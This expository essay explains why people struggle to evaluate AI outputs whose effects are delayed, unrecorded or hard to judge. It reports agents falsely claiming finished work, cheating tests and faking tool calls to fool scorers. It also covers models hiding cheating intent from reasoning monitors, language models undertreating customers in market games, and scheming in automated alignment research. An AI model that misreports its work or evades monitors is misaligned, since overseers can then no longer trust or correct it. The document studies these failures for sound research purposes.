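An AI agent has the most incentive to fake success when a task is impossible, because an honest agent can only admit failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the models' developers on impossible coding tasks. In 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

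Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Evaluators may have rated a confident claim of completion higher than an honest account of unfinished work, which would be deceptive inflation. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always finished them. In that case, claiming to finish and actually finishing would have earned the same reward, and the difference would have appeared only when the work became long or tedious.

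### Evidence that the agent didn't write

A log kept by the surrounding software can help evaluators check an agent's report, as a second camera would help them check the robot hand. The log records which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. Smyth and colleagues used such records to identify the false claims. An agent's written reasoning is a weaker substitute, and developers reported in 2026 that their models' reasoning had become less readable.

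Somebody still has to compare the report with the log, which may be long. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this, guided by the types of false claim they had found. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. They scored the detector against their own labels, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors.

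An accurate log of commands can still leave the outcome unclear. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place had run a successful upload, and the user discovered the mistake only by looking at the pull request. To check a claim about an outcome, the evaluator needs a record of the resulting state, such as which version a server is running now. The hospital could have its servers report the version number directly to the engineer.

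Other claims concern how the software will behave, and someone other than the agent should test those under real conditions. One agent tested a plugin, a small add-on program, with a stand-in for the software that would use it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An independent tester also has to choose conditions that the agent may have overlooked. In another case, two tests of a database change passed, but the change did not handle one type of table included in the task, and neither test covered that type.

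Agents may tamper with the records too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents expected the scoring system to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. The records therefore have to come from software that the agents can't alter.

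The same evidence could improve training if developers scored a report's accuracy separately from the work it describes. Yang and colleagues suggest testing such a score on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it leaves out real achievements. The score should favour the accurate one, because penalising only false claims would teach agents to say as little as possible. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

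According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported that training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure reduced false claims by its o3 model. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models either claimed to be complete or didn't mention the gap.

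## When effects come late or are never recorded

The hospital engineer can use a log that the agent can't alter to find out what the agent did, but not what will happen on the ward next month. The nurses will start ignoring the new software's warnings only after weeks of seeing too many, so the log can't include this when the engineer has to decide.

The effects of the warnings come too late for the engineer's verdict, and other results never come. If a warning stops a nurse from giving a wrong dose, the patient recovers as usual, and nobody can point to the harm the warning prevented. If the engineer rejects a change, nobody finds out how it would have worked. Sometimes the hospital could learn the result by waiting, but that is too dangerous because nobody can undo a fatal dose. In each case, she has to predict the result instead of observing it.

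### How people learn to predict results

Before Kahneman and Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein had studied fire commanders and others who often make good decisions without deliberating, while Kahneman had studied the mistakes experts make when they trust their intuition. They agreed that expert intuition is a matter of recognising cues. A person can learn which cues go with which results only if the results follow the cues regularly and she sees them quickly and clearly enough to connect the two. If a result comes 18 months later, she will have forgotten the cue, and many other things will have affected the result.

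In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman writes that anaesthetists quickly see the effects of what they do, while radiologists learn little about whether their diagnoses were right. He adds that psychotherapists see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, so they become good at finding words that calm people. But therapists rarely learn how patients fare in the long run, so experience doesn't teach them which treatment suits which patient.

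Someone who rates an AI system's medical advice is in much the same position as the therapist. She sees immediately whether an answer is clear and polite, but she never hears from the patients. After a year she will probably be better at judging how an answer reads, but not whether the advice works.

Results can also mislead when the judge has influenced them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted.

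The engineer's verdicts affect which results she sees. Suppose she reviews 100 changes, of which 20 are bad. She approves 65 good ones and 5 bad ones, and she rejects 15 of each. Only the approved changes go into use, so she learns that 65 of her 70 approvals, or 93%, turned out well. Only 80 of her 100 verdicts were right, but she never learns that 15 of the changes she rejected were good. She therefore sees failures that give her reason to be stricter, but no results that would give her reason to be more lenient. The hospital could run some rejected changes alongside the old software without acting on the doses they calculate, but it would be spending money and time on changes it has already decided not to use.

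### What a delay costs

When a result does arrive, it may concern a system that nobody uses any more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading model kept its lead for a median of seven weeks. If the hospital needs 18 months, or 78 weeks, to learn how AI-written software affected its patients, the lead will have changed about

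78 / 7 ≈ 11

times by then. This is a rough count, because a few long leads would make the average longer than the median and the number of changes smaller. The hospital also needn't switch whenever the lead changes. But a developer who trained a new model on these results would be correcting the mistakes of a much older one.

Late results are still useful for learning about things that stay the same from one model to the next. Nurses who ignore frequent warnings from one program will probably ignore them from its successor.

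### Short-term measures in place of long-term results

Evaluators often get around a delay by measuring something that shows up sooner. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and colleagues (2019) turned this into a statistical method in *The Surrogate Index*. They start from older data that contain both the short-term measures, S, and the long-term result, Y. From these they estimate h(S), the average long-term result for people with a given set of short-term measures. The estimated effect of something new is then

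(average h(S) with the new version) − (average h(S) with the old version)

Suppose the hospital's records show that 10% of patients whose drug level was in the right range on the third day returned to hospital within a year, compared with 20% of the others. The new software raises the share in the right range from 60% to 80%. Without waiting a year, the hospital can predict that the rate of return will fall from 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

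Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. From employment data for the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method gives the right answer only if the new version affects the long-term result, Y, solely through the short-term measures, S. The link between S and Y must also be the same as it was in the older data.

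The condition failed in a well-known case from heart medicine. Patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs were known to suppress. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the short-term measure but more than doubled the death rate, mostly through fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

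Training an AI system on a short-term measure can break the condition even where it used to hold, because the system earns the reward however it improves the measure. If the hospital rewarded its agent for the share of patients in the right range on day three, the agent could learn to schedule blood tests for the hour when the level is most likely to be in range, which would raise the measure without helping the patients. Nobody who produced the older records had a reason to do this, so the link between S and Y in those records would no longer apply.

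### Simulating the outcome

Another option is to simulate the missing result and show it to the evaluator before she gives her verdict. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots this way. The chatbot knows the features of three products, but the customer doesn't. She has to decide which to buy, if any.

They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U(s) be how well the customer will fare if the true state of the world is s, given what she goes on to do. Then

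foresight value = sum over all s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over all s of P(s) × U(s)

where b(s) is the probability she gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability that a simulator gives to it without having seen the conversation. Ordinary RLHF asks for her rating when the conversation ends, so it rewards foresight value. The chatbot can raise that by changing what she believes, but what it tells her has no effect on P.

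Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. In Liang and colleagues' scoring, buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so at most 1. If an honest chatbot tells her that none of the televisions fits, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If a dishonest one leaves her 90% sure that the cheapest television has 8K, she buys it. She expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is the foresight value, but the hindsight value is −1 because the television lacks 8K.

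Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customers. In each trial it talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose what to buy. It then picked the store that had served it better, either immediately or after a simulation showed whether the purchase met its requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller Llama models.

Training one 7-billion-parameter model on immediate verdicts raised the average customer rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value to customers fell to −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher real value, 0.18. The chatbots trained on immediate verdicts had learned to claim features the products didn't have.

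Two hundred people recruited online then each tried one of two chatbots. They received a shopping requirement, chose which questions to ask, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with simulated outcomes |
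|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have seen no difference between the chatbots. Those ratings correlated significantly with real value only for the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. However, the participants were only pretending to need the product, and the task took about five minutes. Real buyers might question a chatbot harder or be angrier afterwards.

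The method needs a simulated customer who reacts as people do and a simulator that gets the outcome right. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. This agreement is high, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

To test the simulator, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the small chatbot's own model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. The real value to customers fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but was still positive. They argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

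That protects against a chatbot that talks the evaluator into false hopes, but not against a simulator that is wrong from the start. In the shop, the correct outcome was already in a table of product features. To simulate the hospital's ward, the model would have to predict how nurses react to frequent warnings. If it treated every warning as read, software that overwhelms nurses would look excellent each time. Training could exploit this error without influencing the simulator, because it would favour whichever outputs the simulator overrated. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt to them.

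A simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period grows. If each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after month 18 can make up at most

0.9^19 ≈ 14%

of the greatest possible total. The proof puts a fixed limit on how good or bad any one month can be. The bound is therefore useful for a television, but it says little about software that might cause a death in month 20, because the limit would have to be large enough to include the death.

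One failure in the experiments involved a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had them. She bought it, and the simulation confirmed that its racks were adjustable, but the outcome of her own purchase couldn't show her that she could have paid less. Liang and colleagues also ran a version with full information about every option, which is possible in a shop with three products but much harder when the alternatives are all the programs the agent could have written.

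### Rating the steps instead of the result

An evaluator who can't wait for an output's results can judge the steps that produced it. This is called process-based feedback, while outcome-based feedback rates an output by its results. For example, an engineer might approve each part of a dosing program because the agent took the formula from a current guideline and tested it on extreme patient weights.

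Early comparisons of feedback on reasoning steps (process-based) and on final answers (outcome-based) used mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers on school problems. Outcome-based feedback needed less labelling, but models trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. To get sound reasoning, the researchers needed either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback.

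*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to harder problems. When a reward model trained on these labels was used to select one of many solutions to each problem, the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

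A program can check the final answers to these problems immediately, so the experiments don't show how well process-based feedback works when the result is missing. Developers have had good reason to use results that are quick and easy to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that rewarding a model mostly for correct final answers produced strong reasoning. The company had also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave up because steps were hard to define and label, and the model learned to exploit the rater.

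Rating the steps can also teach a system to disguise them. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down that it intended to.

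In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so step t earns

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Under MONA, step t earns only

r(t) + a(t)

where a(t) is an overseer's judgement of how promising the step looks for the rest of the task. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it was rewarded when the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, an easy test earned no credit from the later pass, and the model didn't learn the trick.

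The overseer predicts the result instead of waiting for it, so a(t) is close to what Liang and colleagues call foresight value. MONA stops an agent from gaining by a scheme that unfolds over many steps, but the agent can still gain by making a single step look better than it is. MONA also gives no credit to a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand, which could be another move 37.

Judging steps therefore still depends on results from earlier work, because someone has to know which steps usually lead to good outcomes. The engineer trusts a current guideline because researchers once followed patients for months and recorded how they did. For work with no such history, she would be guessing about the steps as much as about the result.

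### When the result is too dangerous to wait for

Griffin, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). He compares it to testing drugs. Giving a drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but if it fails, the patient may already be dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on a person.

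Many commercial tasks offer something in between. A developer could train an AI system to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then an entire company. Each stage is riskier but gives more direct feedback, and an irresponsible company that tried the last stage might still learn something from it. Benchmark performance eventually settles even vague questions, such as whether an idea for improving AI systems is any good.

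Griffin doubts that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has stages like these. The most direct test of a method for aligning a system far more capable than people would be to build and deploy the system. If the method failed, there might be no chance to correct it.

Bowkis and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, apply this concern to a leading plan for AI safety, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. At each stage, people and the current agents study the next generation, estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), and deploy it if they are confident enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the research, they could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

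Their reason is that the research includes many fuzzy tasks. Unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem, a fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has succeeded. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The problem is the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much stronger one is probably such a task, because nobody can safely deploy the stronger model to find out.

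Other sciences also depend on flawed judgement, but later results correct it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Their mistake lasted for decades without serious harm, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

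Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect those of AI agents to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval favours the errors that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more alike than those of different people.
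- A safety assessment may rest on far more research than people could produce, which makes hidden connections between the results harder to spot.
- Methods for aligning very capable systems may rely on arguments or concepts that people can't follow.

Several of these are difficulties that evaluators have in any field. The missing feedback makes them worse, because an error that gets past the reviewers may never come to light without causing harm. The paper argues for this but doesn't include an experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI and human research.

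Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways of training agents for such tasks. One is scalable oversight, for instance by breaking a judgement into smaller ones, though some of these may remain fuzzy. The other is to train agents on a related task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use that skill to design a better test. But without a way to judge the new test, nobody could tell whether the skill had carried over. The training task is a surrogate, as the heart patients' irregular beats were, and it has the same weakness.

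Reviewers who expect hidden errors can avoid becoming overconfident by giving AI-generated research less weight, although they would then learn less from each paper and progress would be slower. This works only if they reduce the weight by roughly the right amount, and they have few results from which to learn what that amount is.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), written before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where people can't test ideas and have to reason them through. The disagreement is partly about how far experiments on current models apply to much stronger ones. Griffin considers this one of the main open questions, along with whether AI systems will improve gradually or in jumps. If they improve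 gradually, each generation is a fairly good guide to the next.

A more practical response is to automate only research with measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the argument by Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to choose problems where a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. Teams of five AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For all ten, the model trained with the top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to others, so the researchers gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each failure.

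The agents also outperformed experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven failures for which they had proposed any. The comparison favours the agents because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents mostly worked on small models, and a deception benchmark is itself a short-term measure of how a model will behave in use. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem with further tests, including simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, but couldn't remove it.

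Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. An agent would judge which directions were promising or what an experiment implied, and researchers would compare its judgement with what later turned out to be true. They would not have to wait for the results or take risks to get them. But this method only covers projects whose results somebody could safely obtain, and the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues most are about systems for which nobody can safely obtain results.

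## Search, experience and credence goods as a model of hard-to-judge outputs

The hospital engineer is in much the same position as a car owner who has paid for a new gearbox. The car runs again, but the owner can't tell whether it needed a gearbox or only some oil. Economists have studied purchases like this since the 1970s, and their research helps explain when people can safely rely on work they can't judge. Recent experiments have used AI systems as the sellers.

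### Three classes of goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a coat, by inspecting it before she pays, but she can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which the buyer can't judge even after using them, and gave repairs as a typical example.

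*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, a car owner can tell whether the car runs after a repair but doesn't know which repair it needed. In the second, someone who buys organic vegetables knows what she wants but can't tell by eating them whether she got it.

AI outputs fall into all three classes. A drawing for a birthday card is a search good. A script that renames a folder of photographs is an experience good, since the user sees the new names as soon as she runs it. The dosing software is a credence good in both senses. Most patients recover even if the dose is slightly wrong, so the hospital can't tell from their recovery whether the dose was right. The engineer also can't tell from the software how thoroughly the agent tested it.

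The class depends on the judge as well as the output. A pharmacologist would recognise the wrong antibiotic rule before anyone used the software, so the rule is a search good for her and a credence good for the engineer. Medicine offers some evidence that such differences matter. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can question them, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

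People who rate outputs for training usually rate them before anyone has used them. As a result, many outputs that are experience goods are as hard for raters to judge as credence goods.

### A seller who knows what the buyer needs

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has either a small or a large problem and doesn't know which. A seller finds out by examining the car. A cheap repair fixes only the small problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The seller can cheat in three ways:

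- Undertreatment: he makes the cheap repair when the problem is large, and the car still doesn't run.
- Overtreatment: he makes the expensive repair when the problem is small.
- Overcharging: he makes the cheap repair and bills the customer for the expensive one.

Only undertreatment comes to light, because the customer drives away in a working car after either of the other two.

Suppose a cheap car repair costs the seller 2 and an expensive one costs 6. He charges 5 for the cheap repair and 9 for the expensive one, and the customer can verify which repair he made, for example by asking for the old part. The seller then earns 3 on either repair, so he has no reason to make the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller who gains nothing by cheating is honest.

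If the seller charged 5 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, his mark-ups would be 3 and 2, so he would always make the cheap repair. If he raised the price of the expensive repair to 10, its mark-up would be 4, so he would always make that one instead.

Under liability, the seller must fix the problem, even if the customer can't see which repair he made. He has no reason to make an unnecessary expensive repair, because it would cost him 4 more without raising the bill. But he charges 9 whichever repair he makes. The table gives average gains per customer.

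| Rule and prices | What the seller does | Customer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, 5 and 9 | Makes the right repair | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Verifiable, 5 and 8 | Always makes the cheap repair | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Verifiable, 5 and 10 | Always makes the expensive repair | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Liable but not verifiable, 5 and 9 | Makes the right repair, always charges 9 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
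| Neither, 5 and 9 | Makes the cheap repair, always charges 9 | −4 | 7 | 3 |

Undertreatment and overtreatment reduce the combined gain to customer and seller, whereas overcharging only moves money from one to the other. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that overcharging does harm in the long run, because people who have paid too much put off their next repair.

Customers in the model know this, so someone who sees prices of 5 and 8 expects the cheap repair every time and goes to a rival who charges 5 and 9. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either verifiability or liability is enough to get every customer the right repair, provided that customers are alike and accept the repair once a seller has examined the car. Competition lowers prices to 2 and 6 under verifiability, and to a single price of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, the average cost of a repair, under liability.

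Under verifiability, customers must also know what each repair costs the seller to work out the mark-ups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that this is a very strong assumption.

### Students as sellers and customers

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, using the same costs and a value of 10 for a solved problem. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds together, and anyone who didn't trade in a round earned 1.6. The researchers ran 16 conditions by switching four features on and off: liability, verifiability, competition (customers could choose among the four sellers) and reputation (customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before). The table covers the conditions without competition or reputation.

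| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Large problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability did not help. Sellers set equal mark-ups in only about 4% of cases. Their most common prices, 6 and 8, gave mark-ups of 4 and 2, which reward undertreatment. These prices look fair because an honest seller and his customer would each earn 3 on average. Customers bought anyway, and under verifiability they earned an average of 1.06 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out.

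Some sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With neither rule in force, 27% of sellers made the right repair in every round, although they could have earned more by cheating.

Customers were also slow to learn. After undertreatment, 32% bought again in the next round, compared with 57% after a successful repair. But a seller who always makes the cheap repair still satisfies the half of his customers who have small problems, which hides much of his cheating. An AI system that gives every question a shallow answer would likewise seem reliable to users who mostly ask easy ones.

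Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% when neither rule applied, but it didn't significantly raise total gains. Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought in more customers, but it significantly raised total gains only under verifiability, from 16% to 34% of what was possible. Adding reputation brought this to 46%, still far below the 84% reached with liability alone.

### Language models as sellers and customers

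Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of the same market with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude played both sides, all customers bought with liability and none did without it. As a seller, Claude cheated both when told to maximise its own payoff and when given no goal.

Erlei then compared human sellers with Claude, using customers recruited online. He told Claude to care only about its own payoff. In one version, he also showed it 300 choices that customers had made in the market with human sellers.

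| | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest possible income, human sellers | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Share of the highest possible income, Claude without examples | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| Share of the highest possible income, Claude with human examples | 38% | 43% | 83% |
| Income of four customers, human sellers | 7.4 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Income of four customers, Claude with human examples | −0.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

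With no rule, 66% of customers bought from a human seller and at most 50% from Claude. Under liability, about 78% bought whether the seller was human or Claude. But Claude usually set higher prices, so more of the gains went to the seller.

Under verifiability, Claude learned from the human examples to charge 4 and 8, which gave it the same mark-up on both repairs, and it attracted as many customers as human sellers did. It then gave every customer the cheap repair, although the expensive one would have earned it the same. In theory, equal mark-ups make sellers honest, but this assumes that sellers don't cheat when they gain nothing by it. Claude did cheat, whereas most of Erlei's human sellers were honest even when cheating would have earned them more. A developer who removes the reward for cheating therefore can't assume that the AI system will be honest.

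In another experiment, human sellers could let Claude set the prices and choose the repairs. Most did, and more did when they could choose Claude's goal. The most popular goals were the seller's own payoff and the combined payoff of seller and customer. In the market with no rule, the share choosing a self-interested Claude fell from 53% to 11% when customers could see the goal the seller had chosen. That market reached 74% of the highest possible income when goals were visible and 52% when they were hidden.

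Disclosure worked because every disclosed goal was the one Claude had received. Erlei warns that without regulation, sellers would claim good goals whatever goals they had chosen. Even an honest disclosure reveals only the instruction, and Claude didn't always carry it out as a customer would hope. When Claude played both customer and seller under verifiability, sellers told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the large problems.

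In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both the sellers and the customers. They ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rule and seller's goal, and 15 markets of 16 rounds for most combinations. The customers looked at prices and ignored mark-ups. In one-round markets with verifiability, self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9 on average, which gives the equal mark-ups of the example above, and no customer bought from them. Sellers without a stated goal charged 4 and 7, and every customer bought. Those prices reward undertreatment, and a customer who always gets the cheap repair earns only 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average.

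Over 16 rounds, prices fell until most customers were buying, but the sellers hardly became more honest. In the market with only competition, sellers without a stated goal undertreated nearly all large problems, compared with 73% for the students in 2011. Sellers told to care about fairness undertreated only 2%. Reputation raised customers' income when sellers had no stated goal, but cut it from 160 to 55 when sellers were self-interested, below the 102 customers would have earned by staying out of the market.

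Each experiment used only one model, and Erlei chose Claude partly because the other models he tried couldn't follow the game. The models played as "Player A" and "Player B" with prices from 1 to 11, so the rates of cheating are weak evidence of how often an AI system would cheat in real work. They are better evidence that the theory's assumptions about honesty and about how customers interpret mark-ups can fail for language models.

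### Which remedies carry over

Liability was the most reliable remedy in all these experiments, and it doesn't require the customer to understand the repair. The hospital could sign a contract that makes the software company pay for harm from wrong doses. The company would then have a reason to hire the pharmacologist the hospital lacks.

But liability depends on someone noticing the failure and proving its cause. In the model, an undertreated car doesn't run, whereas a wrong dose often leaves no such sign. Erlei and Meub note that fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove even with human experts. Liability also doesn't prevent overcharging. The nearest equivalent of overcharging in AI is an agent that claims to have done more work than it did, like those that reported complete reviews after skipping files.

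A warranty gives the seller a similar incentive by contract. If the seller promises to repair any fault that appears in the first year, it has reason to find the common faults beforehand. The promise does little about harm that takes longer to appear.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of verifiability is a log that the agent can't alter. The 2011 experiment suggests that a log won't help much if the rewards still favour the wrong kind of work. If evaluators favour long outputs, for example, length carries the higher mark-up, and training produces padding, which is a form of overtreatment. To equalise the mark-ups, a developer would have to know what each kind of work costs the system, but an AI system doesn't have costs in the way a seller does.

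Many countries separate diagnosis from treatment by having doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. A 2007 study by Toshiaki Iizuka found that in Japan, where many doctors did both, the profit on each drug influenced what they prescribed. The hospital could similarly have one AI system decide which changes the software needs and another write them. A developer could also avoid rewarding the first system for the amount of work it recommends.

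The diagnosis would still be hard to judge. In *Experts vs. Discounters*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007) studied experts whose diagnoses take effort that customers cannot see. These experts compete with discounters who sell without diagnosing, so the experts may withhold advice if customers can take it and buy elsewhere. A separate diagnostician therefore needs its own reward for diagnosing well, and someone has to judge how well it did.

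Second opinions are expensive in the model because every seller has to examine the car again. They can also undermine the single price that sellers charge under liability. At a price of 4, customers with small problems pay 2 more than their repairs cost, which covers the loss on large repairs. If another examination is cheap enough, a rival can offer only cheap repairs for 3 and draw those customers away. The other sellers then have to charge at least 6, and some customers pay for two examinations.

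The cost of a second review matters less for AI outputs, since another system can often review a change for a few cents. If the two systems disagree, the engineer learns that at least one is wrong, though not which. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the change is correct than it seems.

### When the seller errs without cheating

The customer in the model can protect herself because she can work out the seller's incentives from his prices. An evaluator has no prices to work from. She may know that training rewards an AI system for earning approval, but this is equally true of its good and bad outputs, so it doesn't help her tell them apart. The customer can also refuse to buy, while someone who rates two answers for training usually has to prefer one, even if she can't judge either.

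The seller in the model also never misdiagnoses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out differences in skill and effort, which they consider less specific to credence goods but no less important. An AI system may give the wrong treatment because it has misunderstood the problem. Suppose an honest seller charges 5 and 9 but misdiagnoses 20% of customers in each group. Those with large problems gain 0.8 × (10 − 9) + 0.2 × (0 − 5) = −0.2 on average. Those with small problems gain 0.8 × (10 − 5) + 0.2 × (10 − 9) = 4.2. The average customer gains 2 instead of 3, although the seller still earns 3 and has no incentive to cheat. Equal mark-ups can't recover this loss. Liability might, but only if the person who pays for the errors can improve the diagnosis.

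Training can still make honest errors resemble fraud. A mechanic who makes random mistakes will do too little work for some customers and too much for others, whereas a system trained on approval tends to keep the errors that make its work look better. The credence-goods model can help predict how a system's errors will be biased, even if the system has no motive to cheat. Changing what evaluators reward may remove that bias, but the system will still make mistakes where it lacks knowledge, for example of pharmacology.

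## Why evaluators often do not notice that they cannot judge

The car owner in the economists' model knows that he can't tell which repair his car needs, so he looks at prices and guarantees instead. Nothing warned the hospital engineer who approved the wrong antibiotic dose that they couldn't judge it.

She can notice some of the limits on her judgement. She knows that she had only twenty minutes, and she can ask for more. She also knows that she was skimming by line 2,000, and if a chain of reasoning gets too long, she may realise that she can no longer follow it. But nothing in the code shows that the drug spreads poorly into fat, or that nurses will start clicking warnings away. She would need the same knowledge to notice those problems as to judge them, and evaluators who lack such knowledge often see no reason to ask for help.

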